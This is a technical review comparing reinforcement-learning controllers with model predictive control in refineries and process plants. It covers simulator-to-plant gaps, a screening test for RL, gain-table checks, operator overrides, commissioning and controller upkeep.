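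These numbers need some caution because the simulated runs lasted 90 days and the real ones only three. The researchers reproduced the same heat and electricity demand for both real runs but could not start the tanks at the same temperatures, which could easily account for a difference of 0.3 cents per kWh. The shortfall of 3.5 K is harder to explain this way, since the rules' shortfall stayed at 1.1 K in both the simulated and real runs.

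The simulator is the most likely cause of the drop. The researchers built it from a specialized library and calibrated it with plant data, but its electricity and gas totals were still off by 6% and 5% over a two-day check. Several calibrated parameters also ended up at the edge of their allowed range, which usually means the fit is compensating for a problem such as a missing effect or a faulty measurement. Lademann and colleagues add that manufacturers often don't disclose how their equipment's local controllers work, so people building a simulator have to guess. Storage is another weak point because hot water sits above cold water in a tank, and three temperature sensors can't show accurately how much heat is left.

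The policy also ran the network strangely, keeping the storage tank active all the time, switching it frequently between charging and discharging, and never using the second power unit. This steadied the temperatures by making the network behave as if it held more water, but it did not take advantage of changing electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues give three connected reasons: the policy received no forecasts, the reward may not have given enough weight to long-term savings, and the discounting made future savings count for too little. With three-minute steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a saving made a day (480 steps) from now would count for less than 1% of the same saving today.

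These reasons explain why the policy missed some savings, but not why it did worse on the real network, because it behaved the same way in simulation. The lack of forecasts may not be decisive either. In *Optimal Energy Scheduling*, Zebenholzer (2025) reports that an RL controller for battery and hydrogen storage performed comparably to MPC even though the RL controller used only current measurements.

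The safeguards worked as designed but still allowed poor control. During production, the software took over only if the middle of the buffer fell below 45 °C, while the top was supposed to be at 70 °C. A policy could therefore deliver water several degrees too cold for days without the software taking over.

Training on the real equipment can avoid part of the problem. *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) compared two policies that adjusted the gains of a PI controller. Both used the same training settings, but one was trained on a real hydraulic actuator and the other on a model of it. The policy trained on the real device followed every test signal better except the slowest, where the two were about equal. This approach is less practical for a distillation column, which cannot run thousands of short trials at little expense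 as an actuator can.

### Checking whether RL is worth trying

In all the studies so far, researchers had to train a policy before they could tell whether it was any good. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2026) proposes a screening test for problems where RL has little chance of beating MPC. The test needs only a model and some measured data.

The first part simulates two MPCs under the same random disturbances. One uses the ordinary model and assumes no disturbances, while the other knows each disturbance in advance. The knowledge advantage is the average of

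κ = 1 − (cost with full knowledge) / (cost with the ordinary model)

If the costs are 89 and 100, κ is 0.11. A low value means even perfect knowledge would hardly help, so there would be little for a learned policy to improve. κ is low when the model's errors are harmless or the MPC's feedback corrects them.

If κ is high, the second part of the test checks whether a controller could learn what the model is missing. It looks for a relation between the model's prediction errors and the states and inputs that preceded them. A controller can learn errors that follow such a pattern, but no amount of training would help it anticipate purely random ones. On the example column, a model that always underestimated the pressure drop near flooding would pass this part, while random fluctuations in the pressure drop would fail it. To allow for coincidences, the test also pairs the errors from one run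 with the states from another, and counts only a relation stronger than these mismatched pairs produce.

Schulte and colleagues then trained PPO and SAC policies to see whether the test had been right. They tuned the MPC and the policies with the same automatic software and trained each algorithm five times. The table shows the average cost of the better algorithm.

| Simulated problem | κ | MPC cost | Best RL cost |
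|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced on a cart, noise in speed | 0.11 | 101.4 | 103.5 |
| Same, noise in all four states | 0.88 | 88.0 | 93.3 |
| Same, friction and uneven track missing from the model | 0.98 | 104.2 | 96.3 |
| Stirred-tank reactor, wrong reaction rates | 0.003 | 1332.1 | 1345.5 |
| Quadrotor near the ground | 0.04 | 4.07 | 4.59 |

Under the test, RL was worth considering only for the cart with the missing friction, where SAC beat MPC in all five training runs. In the other four problems, MPC beat the better RL algorithm every time. The reactor, the problem closest to process control, had a wrong model, but it changed slowly compared with the time between control moves, so the MPC could correct the errors as they appeared. The RL policies were also less predictable. On the cart with noise in all states, PPO's average cost was 251 with a standard deviation of 92, and on two other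 problems one of the algorithms failed to converge.

The screening took about nine minutes for the reactor, while tuning and training the better algorithm took two and a half hours. That saving in computing time is small for a refinery, which would gain much more from avoiding an RL project that was unlikely to be profitable. But the test is currently too slow for a typical refinery controller. The step that estimates the range of disturbances took more than two hours for a system with ten outputs.

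A positive result is also weaker evidence than a negative one. Only one of the five problems produced a positive result, and Schulte and colleagues say only that such a result means RL may help. The MPC that lost also had no way to learn about the friction. If the prediction errors follow a pattern, engineers could fit it and add it to the MPC's model. A high score on both parts is therefore a reason to improve the model first, and to consider replacing MPC only if that proves impractical.

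### Where RL won and where it did not

Most of RL's wins over MPC came when the MPC's model was seriously wrong and nobody had corrected it. Schulte and colleagues cite a study of adaptive cruise control in which RL beat MPC when the modelling errors were large and performed about the same when they were small. In another study they cite, on a pendulum on a cart, nonlinear MPC performed better than RL when researchers could identify the correct parameters. When they could not, RL performed better once the error passed a certain size.

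The survey by Bloor and colleagues describes a similar result from biotechnology, where a learned policy for a batch bioprocess outperformed a nonlinear MPC because it coped better with uncertainty and model error. The policy first trained on an approximate model, then continued to learn from one batch to the next. Batch processes suit this approach because each batch is a fresh trial with a result at the end. But even on batch processes, RL does not always outperform MPC. *Benchmark study of reinforcement learning in controlling and optimizing batch processes* (Zhu, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) found the two comparable on a simulated bioreactor and a simulated industrial polyol process, although RL needed less computation in service.

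RL also outperforms MPC when MPC cannot finish its calculation in time. *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (2026) studies control of a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields for fusion research. The control system has to act every 20 milliseconds, and measurements take 8 to 11 of those. The learned policy needed 0.29 milliseconds, while the best MPC, which tried out many sequences of moves on a learned model, needed about 42. A faster implementation might narrow that gap, and both times would be negligible in a refinery.

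RL at best matched MPC when MPC had an accurate model or when the process was slow enough for feedback to correct a poor one. RL did badly when it had to satisfy several hard limits without the structure of a recipe, when disturbances went beyond its training range, and when a policy trained on a simulator moved to real equipment. A continuous refinery unit with a well-maintained MPC meets most of the conditions that favor MPC. RL has better prospects in batch and biological processes whose models are poor and hard to improve, provided the plant can tolerate losing the batches that the policy spoils while it learns.

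## What engineers and operators can check in each controller

MPC does worst when its model is seriously wrong, so it matters whether anyone can spot the error before it upsets the plant. An engineer can lay out a linear MPC's model as a table of numbers and check each one against the physics of the process. A neural network's weights can't be checked this way because none of them corresponds to a particular valve or temperature.

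### Reading a gain table

For each MV and CV it connects, a linear MPC stores how the CV moves after a step change in the MV. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues report in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* that practitioners commonly reduce each response to three numbers: the gain (the size of the response once the plant has settled), the delay before the CV starts to move, and the time constant. This makes the model slightly less accurate, but someone who is not a control expert can judge whether each number is plausible.

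Suppose a large methanol column makes 150 tonnes an hour of top product and 100 of bottom product. The controller moves the reflux and the reboiler heat, with the heat expressed as the extra vapour that reaches the condenser. These illustrative gains are in percentage points:

| | 1 t/h more reflux | 1 t/h more vapour |
|---|---|---|
| Water in top product | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| Methanol in bottom product | +0.25 | −0.4 |

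The signs agree with physics, since each move purifies one product at the other's expense.

An engineer can also check the sizes. If reflux and vapour both rise by 1 t/h, the flow of top product stays the same, since it is the difference between them. By the table, the top product then contains 0.1 points less water and the bottom product 0.15 points less methanol, and each of these changes amounts to 0.15 t/h. The two amounts match, as they must when the product flows are unchanged.

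Software that fits models to plant tests does not necessarily check that a model's gains for material entering and leaving balance. Boder warns in *Switching off* that the software can produce a statistically sound model in which they don't, for instance because a flow meter reads wrongly.

Elnawawi and colleagues consider a gain's sign more important than its size for understanding what the steady-state optimizer does. But a wrong size in the table can produce a wrong sign in the controller's behavior. Suppose the test had given +0.6 for the effect of reflux on the bottom product, instead of +0.25. Every sign in the table is still right. To add 1 t/h of vapour without changing the water in the top product, the controller must also add 0.8 t/h of reflux. The combined effect on methanol in the bottom product is

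correct table: 0.25 × 0.8 − 0.4 = −0.2

wrong table: 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.08

With the wrong table, the controller would cut the heat to purify the bottom product when it should add heat. The balance check exposes this error. According to the wrong table, raising reflux and vapour together would make the top product purer and the bottom product less pure with the product flows unchanged, which is impossible.

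Elnawawi and colleagues call the calculation behind these combined effects partial pivoting. It converts the raw gains into the ones that apply while the controller holds certain CVs at their limits. This can make a gain change sign or disappear. Engineers typically spend a lot of time reviewing the pivoted gains before a controller goes into service.

### One wrong sign

Suppose someone enters the effect of vapour on the top product as −0.4 instead of +0.4, but the rest of the table is correct. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the controller waits for the column to settle between moves.

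The controller reaches its target, though slowly, as long as it can move both reflux and heat. If the top product contains 0.3 points too much water, the right response is to add 1.2 t/h of reflux and 0.75 t/h of vapour. The controller adds only 0.4 and 0.25 t/h, because in its model both moves remove water, and the water falls by 0.1 points. Its bias correction then accounts for the shortfall, and the next round removes a third of the remaining excess.

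Excess methanol in the bottom product is harder to correct. The controller removes 0.3 points of it by cutting the reflux by 0.4 t/h and adding 0.5 t/h of vapour, but this puts 0.4 points more water into the top product. The controller then has to remove that water a third at a time. An operator would think the controller clumsy and might blame its tuning.

Then the reflux pump reaches its maximum. Suppose the top product is 0.1 points above its water limit and the bottom product is comfortably within specification. The controller can now correct the water only by changing the heat, so it should cut the vapour by 0.25 t/h. With the wrong sign, it adds 0.25 t/h instead, and the excess water doubles to 0.2 points. The next correction adds 0.5 t/h and raises the excess to 0.4 points. The corrections keep growing until the heat reaches its limit or an operator steps in.

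Tests in normal operation could easily miss this error, since it becomes dangerous only when the reflux runs out. But an engineer who looked at the top row would see two negative numbers and know that one was wrong. Operators can also spot the error, without knowing any of the mathematics, by comparing the falling water predicted on the screen with the rising water measured by the analyser. Forbes and colleagues recommend showing operators the predicted values.

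### Active limits and what each one costs

An engineer can explain most of what an MPC does at steady state from its list of active limits. Elnawawi and colleagues quote the rule that, in controllers that choose their targets by linear programming, the number of manipulated variables between their limits equals the number of controlled variables at their limits.

Suppose the vapour in the methanol column is at the maximum that flooding allows and the water in the top product is at its 2% limit. Reflux is then the only free MV, and the water content is the only CV at a limit. The methanol in the bottom product can drift within its range.

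The same table gives the value of relaxing each limit, called its shadow price. Suppose top product is worth $300 a tonne more than bottom product and vapour costs $10 a tonne. If the customer accepted 0.1 points more water, the controller could cut the reflux by 0.2 t/h and send that liquid out as product, earning $60 an hour. If the column could take 1 t/h more vapour, the controller would add 0.8 t/h of reflux to hold the water content. The remaining 0.2 t/h would become product, earning $50 an hour after the $10 cost of the vapour. Relaxing the limit on the bottom product would earn nothing because the column isn't at that limit. These values apply only to changes small enough that no other limit becomes active.

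Active limits can also explain moves that look wrong. When an instrument malfunctions, operators often narrow the permitted range of a variable, which engineers call clamping it. Elnawawi and colleagues note that a large unit may take days or weeks to return to normal, and by then people may have forgotten the clamp. If someone had clamped the reflux on the example column, the controller could keep the water within its limit only by cutting the vapour, and the column would make less product.

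Boder found an extreme case at a refinery, where the optimizer for a catalytic cracker and several distillation units had been off for a long time. Operators had gradually clamped so many flows, temperatures and product limits that the optimizer had almost nothing left to adjust.

### What refinery operators made of MPC

The refinery's operators had set every one of those limits and could have looked them up, but they had no view of the combined effect. Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) had identified much the same problem in *The MPC elucidator* through a cognitive task analysis, which examines what people need to notice, know and decide when doing a job. They concluded that the standard displays, which spread tables of numbers over several pages, did not effectively help operators monitor MPC, diagnose its problems or control it.

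MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nuclear and Process Control Plants*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces the older screens. One page has about thirty fields for a single CV, the regenerator bed temperature in a catalytic cracker. It shows the current temperature (579.3), the model's prediction (579.36), a future value (579.38), the steady-state value (581.36), and limits of 400 and 600. To see which MVs affect this temperature, an operator had to open another page. According to the slides, a typical controller has 20 to 30 CVs and six to eight MVs.

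That other page was the gain table, the part of MPC that is easiest to check against physics. *Multivariable process matrix display and methods regarding same* (2003), a Honeywell patent by Guerlain, Jamieson and Peter Bullemer, states that generally only process engineers consulted it often, so the table was mostly of use to people other than the operators running the plant.

The Elucidator replaced many of the numbers with small gauges that show where each variable lies between its limits. Symbols mark whether the controller is acting to raise or lower the variable. In the patent's version, the gauges run along the edges of the gain table. An indicator also compares the number of MVs still available with the number of CVs at or beyond their limits, which would have shown the trouble at Boder's refinery immediately. Guerlain and colleagues concluded that good design can improve operators'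 understanding of the automation, though they were judging a display they had designed themselves. Industry contacts told Elnawawi and colleagues that plants had not adopted the display as widely as expected.

Operators have to understand simpler controllers as well. For *Plant + Control System + Human*, Krebsbach and Musliner (2003) visited more than five refineries and formally observed operations for over a week. They found that the average operator had a much coarser idea of how the plant worked than the engineers and senior operators who wrote its procedures.

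One case they studied involved a single temperature loop on a catalytic cracker. When the temperature falls, the loop opens a valve to add hot catalyst, which normally warms the reaction. But when a blower fails and cuts the combustion air by half, adding catalyst makes the temperature fall further. The plant's procedure was to enter an abnormally low setpoint so that the loop would stop adding catalyst. An operator has to understand both the controller and the plant to see why this works.

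MPC makes this harder because it trades one variable against another. Forbes and colleagues describe a paper machine where steam pressure in two dryer sections controls the paper's moisture at two points. A disturbance pushes both moistures off target, and the second steam pressure reaches its limit. With two separate loops, the first moisture returns to its setpoint and the second stays off. MPC lets the first fall below its setpoint to bring the second closer to target. The controller is working correctly, but Forbes and colleagues expect that many operators wouldn't understand why the first moisture was off and might think the controller had overreacted. They recommend highlighting the active limits and discussing examples like this one with operators. Operators who don't understand the MPC may turn it off, or leave everything to it and blame it for every problem.

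These accounts come from observation and professional experience, and few measurements support them. Ranjan and Kaisare noted in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions* (2020) that few studies had systematically measured operators' difficulties with MPC. They proposed a simulated plant with two reactors and a separator, where researchers could record what operators look at and do when the MPC's moves seem wrong.

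Size also limits what engineers can check. The cracker controller at the Burnaby Refinery in Canada has 104 variables, each with a measured value, a target and two limits, so there are more than 400 trends to look through when something goes wrong. The largest controller in Qin and Badgwell's survey has 603 outputs and 283 inputs, so its gain table has 170,649 cells. Most such tables have many empty cells, and an engineer with enough time could check the sign of every remaining gain. But the balance check on the methanol column needed four gains at once, and a table of that size contains about 7 billion such blocks of four, which only software can search.

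MPC is therefore transparent only in a limited sense. An engineer who suspects a gain is wrong can look it up, test it against physics and correct it, but an operator who sees a large controller make an odd move at night may have no practical way to find out why.

### Neural models with vanishing or reversed gains

In the 1990s, some vendors put a neural network inside MPC. The controller still optimized its moves within limits, but engineers no longer had a fixed table to check. They could test how well the network predicted the plant's measurements, but a network can predict them well and still have badly wrong gains.

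A small ripple in the model is enough to do this. Suppose the true effect of vapour on the water in the top product is 0.4 points per t/h, and a fitted model contains an error of

0.05 sin(10x)

where x is the vapour flow in t/h. The model's prediction is never wrong by more than 0.05 points, which could easily be lost in measurement noise. But the slope of the error is 0.5 cos(10x), so the model's gain swings between −0.1 and +0.9. To remove 0.1 points of water, the controller should cut the vapour by 0.25 t/h. Where the model's gain is 0.01, it would try to cut 10 t/h, and where the gain is −0.1, it would add 1 t/h.

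In *The State Space Bounded Derivative Network* (2003), Paul Turner and John Guiver of AspenTech, a large MPC vendor, gave ten reasons never to use neural networks in a controller that directly affects a plant. Their case centered on the networks' gain. They plotted the gain of a network trained on industrial data until its error on separate test data was as low as possible. The curve had peaks and troughs that followed where the data happened to lie, and they argued that no sensible engineer would accept it as the gain of the process.

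Gains vanish because of the way a common type of network is built. With one input, its output is

y = c + Σ aᵢ tanh(wᵢx + bᵢ)

where a, b, c and w are fitted numbers. The function tanh levels off at −1 and +1, so far from the training data every term is flat and the gain approaches zero. Gains can reverse because some terms rise with x while others fall, and nothing in ordinary training prevents the falling ones from dominating somewhere.

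Vendors knew about this and added safeguards. Turner and Guiver describe a patented method that puts hard limits on the gain and blends the network with another model, which takes over where data are scarce. Qin and Badgwell report that AspenTech's own Aspen Target similarly used only the linear part of its model when extrapolating. A controller that uses a network where it has data and a linear model elsewhere is a reasonable design, so Turner and Guiver go too far in treating the need for such safeguards as proof that the technology was unsuitable. Their stronger point is that checks at a sample of operating conditions cannot rule out a reversed gain at conditions in between.

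Their alternative, the bounded derivative network, begins with the gain. They take an ordinary tanh network as the formula for the slope and integrate it to get the model. The integral of tanh x is log(cosh x), and one of their examples is

y = log(cosh x) + 1.1x

slope = tanh x + 1.1

Since tanh x lies between −1 and 1, the slope lies between 0.1 and 2.1 for every value of x. Even when the model has many terms and inputs, engineers can calculate bounds on each gain from the weights and make the fitting software enforce them. Far from the data, the model becomes a straight line with a plausible slope.

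This restores much of what engineers could check in a gain table, because they can state the sign and range of each gain in advance and know that the model's gains stay within them everywhere. The guarantee covers only the model, though, and the plant's own gain sometimes reverses. A model whose gain had to be positive would have been wrong when the cracker lost its combustion air, just when it mattered. Bounding each gain separately may also allow a bad combination. On the methanol column, when the effect of reflux on the bottom product was 0.6, all four signs were right but the controller would still have moved the heat the wrong way.

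The method reached working plants. Turner and Guiver count more than 30 applications in polymer production, and AspenTech built the network into a controller, Aspen Apollo, which ran at SABIC's polyethylene plant in Gelsenkirchen, Germany. Turner and Guiver quote SABIC's IT manager, who credited it with faster changes between grades, higher throughput and less off-specification product, but without giving figures. The main evidence here against neural networks therefore came from a company selling a replacement for them, although anyone can check the mathematics.

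### Explaining a learned policy

A learned policy has gains too, but they describe the controller's response instead of the plant's. An engineer can find them by raising one measurement slightly, holding the others constant and recording how the policy's move changes. On the methanol column, more water in the top product should lead to more reflux. If the policy cuts the reflux instead, it has a fault, but the test doesn't show whether the cause is the simulator, the reward or too little training. With MPC, the fault would be a wrong entry in the table, which the engineer could correct directly.

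This kind of sensitivity test can also mislead because neighbouring trays in a column warm and cool together. Raising one temperature alone describes a state that the plant never reaches, so the network's output there may mean little. The result also holds only near the test conditions. A policy may cut the feed correctly when the pressure drop is slightly high, then stop responding at pressure drops well beyond its training because its tanh functions have levelled off. Turner and Guiver found the same vanishing gain in models, but here it occurs in the controller itself.

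For a learned policy, predicted trajectories are easier to provide than shadow prices. Engineers can run the policy on its simulator and show operators where it would take the plant. As with MPC, repeated forecast errors are a warning. If a limit is one of the policy's inputs, engineers can estimate its shadow price by using the policy's critic to see how the value changes when the limit moves, but the critic's errors may be larger than that change.

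*Digital Twin and Smart Automation for Bitumen Extraction Process* (Soesanto, 2024) compares an RL policy's decisions with the physics of a vessel in which bitumen separates from sand and water. The policy chose setpoints and selected which of several models the MPC below it should use. Soesanto varied the level of the interface between layers and the density of the tailings (the waste drawn off), and calculated the effects on bitumen recovery, outflows and particle settling speed. The policy's trade-offs made physical sense. The best choice of model depended on the density of the tailings as well as the grade of ore, a finding engineers could use even without the policy.

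Agreement with physics is good evidence about the conditions he examined but weaker evidence about the policy as a whole, because people can often find a physical reason for a decision once they have seen it. In a stricter test, engineers would use the explanation to predict the policy's moves in new situations. The comparison also depends on the simulator, so an error in how it models settling could make a poor decision look sensible.

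After-the-fact explanations of a policy's behavior can be uncertain. Lademann and colleagues gave three plausible reasons why their policy constantly used the storage tank in the Darmstadt heating network, but to separate the effect of each, they would have to retrain the policy with one cause removed at a time.

Designers can avoid some of this by giving the policy less to decide, as Brandner and Lucia did when they had RL set only the numbers in a recipe. An engineer can read those numbers before a batch starts and reject a temperature that is too high, without knowing how the network chose it. But nobody can see why the policy preferred one recipe to another, and numbers that are each reasonable may still work badly together.

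Brandner and Lucia ran their batches in simulation, and Soesanto tested his explanations against physics, so neither result shows whether plant operators would catch a bad decision in time. One reason to measure this directly is that, for years, engineers found the gain tables in MPC displays useful while operators rarely opened them. Researchers could use a testbed like Ranjan and Kaisare's to have the same operators monitor an MPC and a learned policy, introduce a fault such as a reversed gain, and record how long the operators take to notice it with each controller.

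## Commissioning, operator override and upkeep

Operators usually encounter a new MPC weeks before it controls anything, because engineers have to disturb the plant to build its model. A learned policy would go through many of the same stages before it ran a unit, but several of the checks compare the MPC's predictions with the plant's behavior, and a policy on its own makes no predictions.

### From plant test to closed loop

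Commissioning begins with a pre-test, in which engineers step each MV, retune the PID loops and look for faults such as badly placed sensors. Darby and colleagues say that plants must repair any valve that sticks by more than about 2%. Engineers retune the PID loops at this stage because the MPC's model includes the loops' behavior, so retuning them later can make the model wrong.

Engineers then run the plant test. In the conventional test that Qin and Badgwell describe, they watch the unit around the clock for 5 to 15 days and step each MV 8 to 15 times, usually one at a time. Each response should be at least six times as large as the noise. On the methanol column, 1 t/h more reflux removes 0.5 percentage points of water from the top product. If the analyser's noise is 0.05 points, the water content has to change by 0.3 points, which takes a reflux step of 0.6 t/h. The column can't make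 that change at its 2% water limit without spoiling product, so it has to run purer than necessary, and less profitably, until the test ends.

Operators may intervene to keep the plant out of trouble, as long as they don't move several MVs together. Suppose an operator added 1 t/h of vapour every time the reflux rose by 1 t/h. The water would fall by 0.1 points each time, and nobody could tell from that whether the gains were −0.5 and +0.4, the true values, or −0.3 and +0.2.

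Engineers then discard any data spoiled by upsets and fit the model to the rest. Testing and fitting often take more than half of the project time, according to Darby and colleagues. Qin and Badgwell found that engineers had no tool for judging when they had enough data, so they generally tested for too long. Newer software shortens the test by moving many MVs at once while a controller keeps the plant within its limits. Zhu and Patwardhan, in *Towards a Low Cost and High Performance MPC*, caution that engineers who use this method on a first installation have less chance to learn how the plant behaves. Darby and colleagues think engineers learn enough from the pre-test and the early days of the test.

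After simulations with deliberate model errors, engineers connect the controller to live measurements with the loop open, so it receives data and calculates moves but does not apply them. Operators continue to run the unit while the engineers compare the controller's predictions with what happens. For example, the model might predict that adding 0.4 t/h of reflux will lower the water content by 0.2 points. If an operator makes that change and the analyser shows a drop of only 0.1, the model's gain is probably twice the real one.

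Closing the loop and tuning typically take two to three weeks. Darby and colleagues estimate that 50–70% of this effort goes into the models, such as changing a gain to get acceptable control. Some combinations of limits occur only in summer or winter, so the plant needs an engineer who understands the controller long after the project officially ends.

### Commissioning a learned policy

A learned policy needs the same working valves and sensors as model predictive control. Its training usually starts on a simulator, so engineers may still have to run a plant test to build or calibrate that simulator. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) proposes continuing the training on the plant.

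Engineers can simulate deliberate model errors as easily for a policy as for an MPC, but the open-loop check is much weaker for a policy. A policy connected to live measurements produces moves without predictions, and if the operator makes a different move, nobody can tell how the policy's move would have turned out. Engineers can run the simulator alongside the plant and compare its predictions with the measurements, but that tests only the simulator. Advisory mode gives more direct evidence, since operators enter some of the policy's moves and see the results. ENEOS Materials brought its learned controller into service in phases.

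A learned policy also takes longer to adjust than an MPC. If an MPC moves the reflux too fast, an engineer can raise one weight and see the effect within minutes. Software can slow a policy's moves in a similar way. But if the policy was trained on a simulator with a wrong gain, someone has to correct the simulator, retrain the network and repeat the tests. Model corrections take up most of an MPC's commissioning, so a policy could easily need several rounds of retraining.

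### What operators can change

Boder notes that operators on most sites have the final say and can switch the controller off. At most plants they can also remove a manipulated variable or a noncritical controlled variable from the controller, or narrow the limits on either.

In the methanol column, the vapour is at its maximum, the top product is at its 2% water limit, and the bottom product is well within specification. A change in the feed then adds 0.2 points of water to the top product. As before, top product is worth $300 a tonne more than bottom product, and vapour costs $10 a tonne. The table shows where the optimizer settles the column in each case.

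| Operator's earlier action | Change in reflux (t/h) | Change in vapour (t/h) | Water above limit (points) | Lost profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.4 | 0 | 0 | $120 |
| Limited the rise in reflux to 0.1 t/h | +0.1 | −0.375 | 0 | $139 |
| Removed reflux from the controller | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | $145 |
| Switched the controller off | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | Product off specification |

With both MVs available, the controller corrects the water with reflux alone, the cheapest option. If the operator has narrowed the reflux range, the controller uses the reflux still available and cuts the vapour to complete the correction. If the operator has removed reflux from the MVs, the controller treats it as a DV. If the operator then adds 0.4 t/h of reflux by hand, the controller predicts 0.2 points less water and restores the vapour without waiting for the analyser.

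Removing a CV can have a larger effect. If the operator removes the water content from the controller because the analyser looks wrong, the optimizer no longer has a limit on water. Each tonne of reflux it cuts becomes a tonne of top product, and less reflux also makes the bottom product purer, so the optimizer cuts the reflux to its lower limit. Forbes and colleagues warn that dropping variables from a large controller is relatively likely to cause unexpected moves, and that operators may question even the correct moves.

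A policy trained with the reflux always available could respond badly to the same operator actions. Suppose it has learned to correct the water with reflux alone, as the MPC does when it can. If the operator narrows the reflux range, software clips the policy's move to 0.1 t/h and the water stays 0.15 points too high. If the operator removes the reflux from the policy's control, the water stays 0.2 points too high, as it would with no controller. The policy might cut the vapour as the error persists, but only if it learned to in training. A safety filter that includes the water limit would cut the vapour immediately, because it solves an optimization problem in which the reflux is fixed.

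### Returning control to the PID loops

Switching off an MPC normally causes no jump, because the MPC has been changing the setpoints of PID loops that keep running, and each loop holds its last setpoint until the operator enters another. Yokogawa's *Engineering Technique For Successful Advanced Control Of Plants Using Multi-Variable Controller* describes a DCS sequence that switches between MPC and ordinary control, and a watchdog that returns the plant to ordinary control if the MPC fails. A watchdog typically checks for a regular signal from the controller's computer, so it detects a crash but not bad moves by a controller that is running normally.

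Some MPCs write directly to a valve, which leaves that valve's PID loop idle. When the loop takes over again, the valve could jump to whatever position the loop calculates. The usual remedy is to make the idle loop follow the valve. The output of a PI loop is

valve position = K × error + I

where K is the loop's gain and I is the term it has accumulated from past errors. The DCS sets the setpoint equal to the present measurement, which makes the error zero, and sets I equal to the present valve position. If the valve is 62% open when the MPC stops, the loop starts at 62%.

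A smooth handover can still leave the plant in a poor state. When the lighter feed threatened to flood the example column, one of the MPC's plans cut the feed from 5 to 4, 3, 2 and 1 before raising it towards 2.5. If the MPC failed just after the fourth move, the feed would stay at 1, less than half of what the column could handle. The operator would have to notice this, perhaps while dealing with many alarms.

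The same arrangements work when a policy that moves setpoints is switched off, but switching one on needs more care. An MPC plans changes from the present setpoint, so it starts from wherever the operator left the plant. A policy may instead calculate a new setpoint without starting from the present one. If the operator is running the feed at 3 and the policy's output is 5, the feed will jump by 2 unless software limits the change.

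### Failed instruments

Engineers specify in advance which CVs are critical. Qin and Badgwell report that when a noncritical CV's measurement fails, DMC-plus and RMPCT replace it with the model's prediction. The controller then has no feedback for that CV, so on the methanol column it would not correct the 0.2 points of water from an unmeasured feed change. If the failure lasts longer than a set time, RMPCT drops the CV from its objective. When a critical CV fails, both products turn off immediately. The water content should be designated critical, given what the optimizer can do without that measurement.

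When a slow analyser is working but has no new result yet, the controller typically skips the bias correction for that CV, and stops controlling the CV if too many executions pass without a new result.

Most products in the survey detected a sensor fault only when the reading went outside preset limits, so they missed drift. If the water analyser reads 0.3 points low, the MPC will cut the reflux by 0.6 t/h to bring the reading up to 2%, and the product will contain 2.3% water. A policy that relies on the same analyser will make the same error. Training it on drifting sensors might teach it to compare the analyser with the tray temperatures, but engineers can add a similar check to an MPC.

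Losing one measurement can also make the remaining control problem harder to solve. Qin and Badgwell describe a simulated failure of the oxygen analyser on a cracker's regenerator, the vessel that burns deposits off the catalyst. The failure left IDCOM-M with two temperatures that responded almost identically to its manipulated variables. A built-in check detected this, and the controller followed a preset priority and controlled only the flue gas temperature. With the check turned off, the same failure led to erratic moves.

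### Ten MVs, 1,024 plants

Each MV can be on or off, so a controller with n MVs may face 2ⁿ versions of the plant. Ten MVs give 1,024 versions, and 18 give 262,144. Many never occur, but Qin and Badgwell consider it nearly impossible to check in advance every version that might. Engineers therefore install MPCs without testing most of these versions. MPC's advantage is that every minute it sets up the optimization problem again for whichever MVs are still on.

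According to Darby and colleagues, the optimizer is most likely to exploit degrees of freedom that exist only in its model when the key manipulated variables are at their limits and it has to use weaker ones. An operator who clamps a strong manipulated variable to calm the plant may therefore make it less stable.

A policy has to learn these versions in training. The designer can give it an on/off signal for each MV and switch MVs off at random. Suppose each of ten MVs is off 5% of the time, independently of the others. All ten are then on in 60% of the training steps. One particular set of three is off, with the other seven on, in about one step in 11,500. A run of 50,000 steps, as in the PC-Gym comparison, would contain about four such steps.

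These counts exaggerate the difficulty, because a network that has learned to manage without the reflux and without the feed, each on its own, may also manage without both. But engineers would have to test that, and they could test only some of the combinations. A cautious plant could turn the policy off whenever an operator creates an untested combination, but it would then lose automatic control of the variables that an MPC would have continued to handle.

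### Why controllers fall out of use

Companies commonly track the service factor, the share of time that a controller is switched on. Forbes and colleagues list it among the basic indicators, but they give no industry-wide figure, and neither do Boder or Darby and colleagues. For the simpler PID loops, Kano and Ogawa report in *The State of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan* that 90% of the loops at a monomer plant were in automatic mode over 30 days, compared with an average of 70% in earlier studies.

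A controller can also have a high service factor and be useless, because it still counts as switched on when operators have clamped all its limits. Boder says such clamping is the most common problem he has seen with these controllers. A few sites prevent it by allowing operators only to change essential limits or switch the whole controller off. Engineers then have to deal with the cause when operators switch it off, but good operators can no longer make smaller adjustments.

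Operators switch controllers off for many reasons. The controller may lack a limit they care about, or its model may no longer match the plant. Boder finds that they tend to switch off all of a large controller instead of isolating the part that causes trouble. A new operator may have missed the training, others don't understand the controller's moves, and some prefer to run the unit by hand. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* also attributes the problem to sticky valves and faulty analysers, and notes that companies have cut the staff who would fix them.

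The shortage of skilled people is prominent in Kano and Ogawa's report of a survey of 305 MPC applications in Japan in 2009. Passing on engineering know-how accounted for 44% of the maintenance problems that users named, responding to deteriorating performance for 33%, and operator education for only 7%. Operator education may matter more than that figure suggests, because at Saudi Aramco, which has more than 100 MPCs, Forbes and colleagues saw clearly better use where operators had basic training and talked regularly with engineers. None of these problems is unique to MPC, and a plant that can't keep one MPC engineer will also struggle to keep someone who can retrain a learned policy.

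Overriding a good controller is expensive. At Mitsubishi Chemical, according to Kano and Ogawa, projects centered on MPC improved energy conservation and production capacity by an average of 3–5%. For a unit that makes $50 million of product a year, that much extra capacity is worth $125,000 to $210,000 a month in sales if all the extra output can be sold. The company's operators had run one ethylene column at constant pressure for more than 20 years before MPC lowered the pressure and increased production. One operator said they had made "an enormous loss for many years". An operator who clamped the pressure at its old value would bring that loss back, though the description of it as enormous is a single remark in a paper whose co-author used to work for the company.

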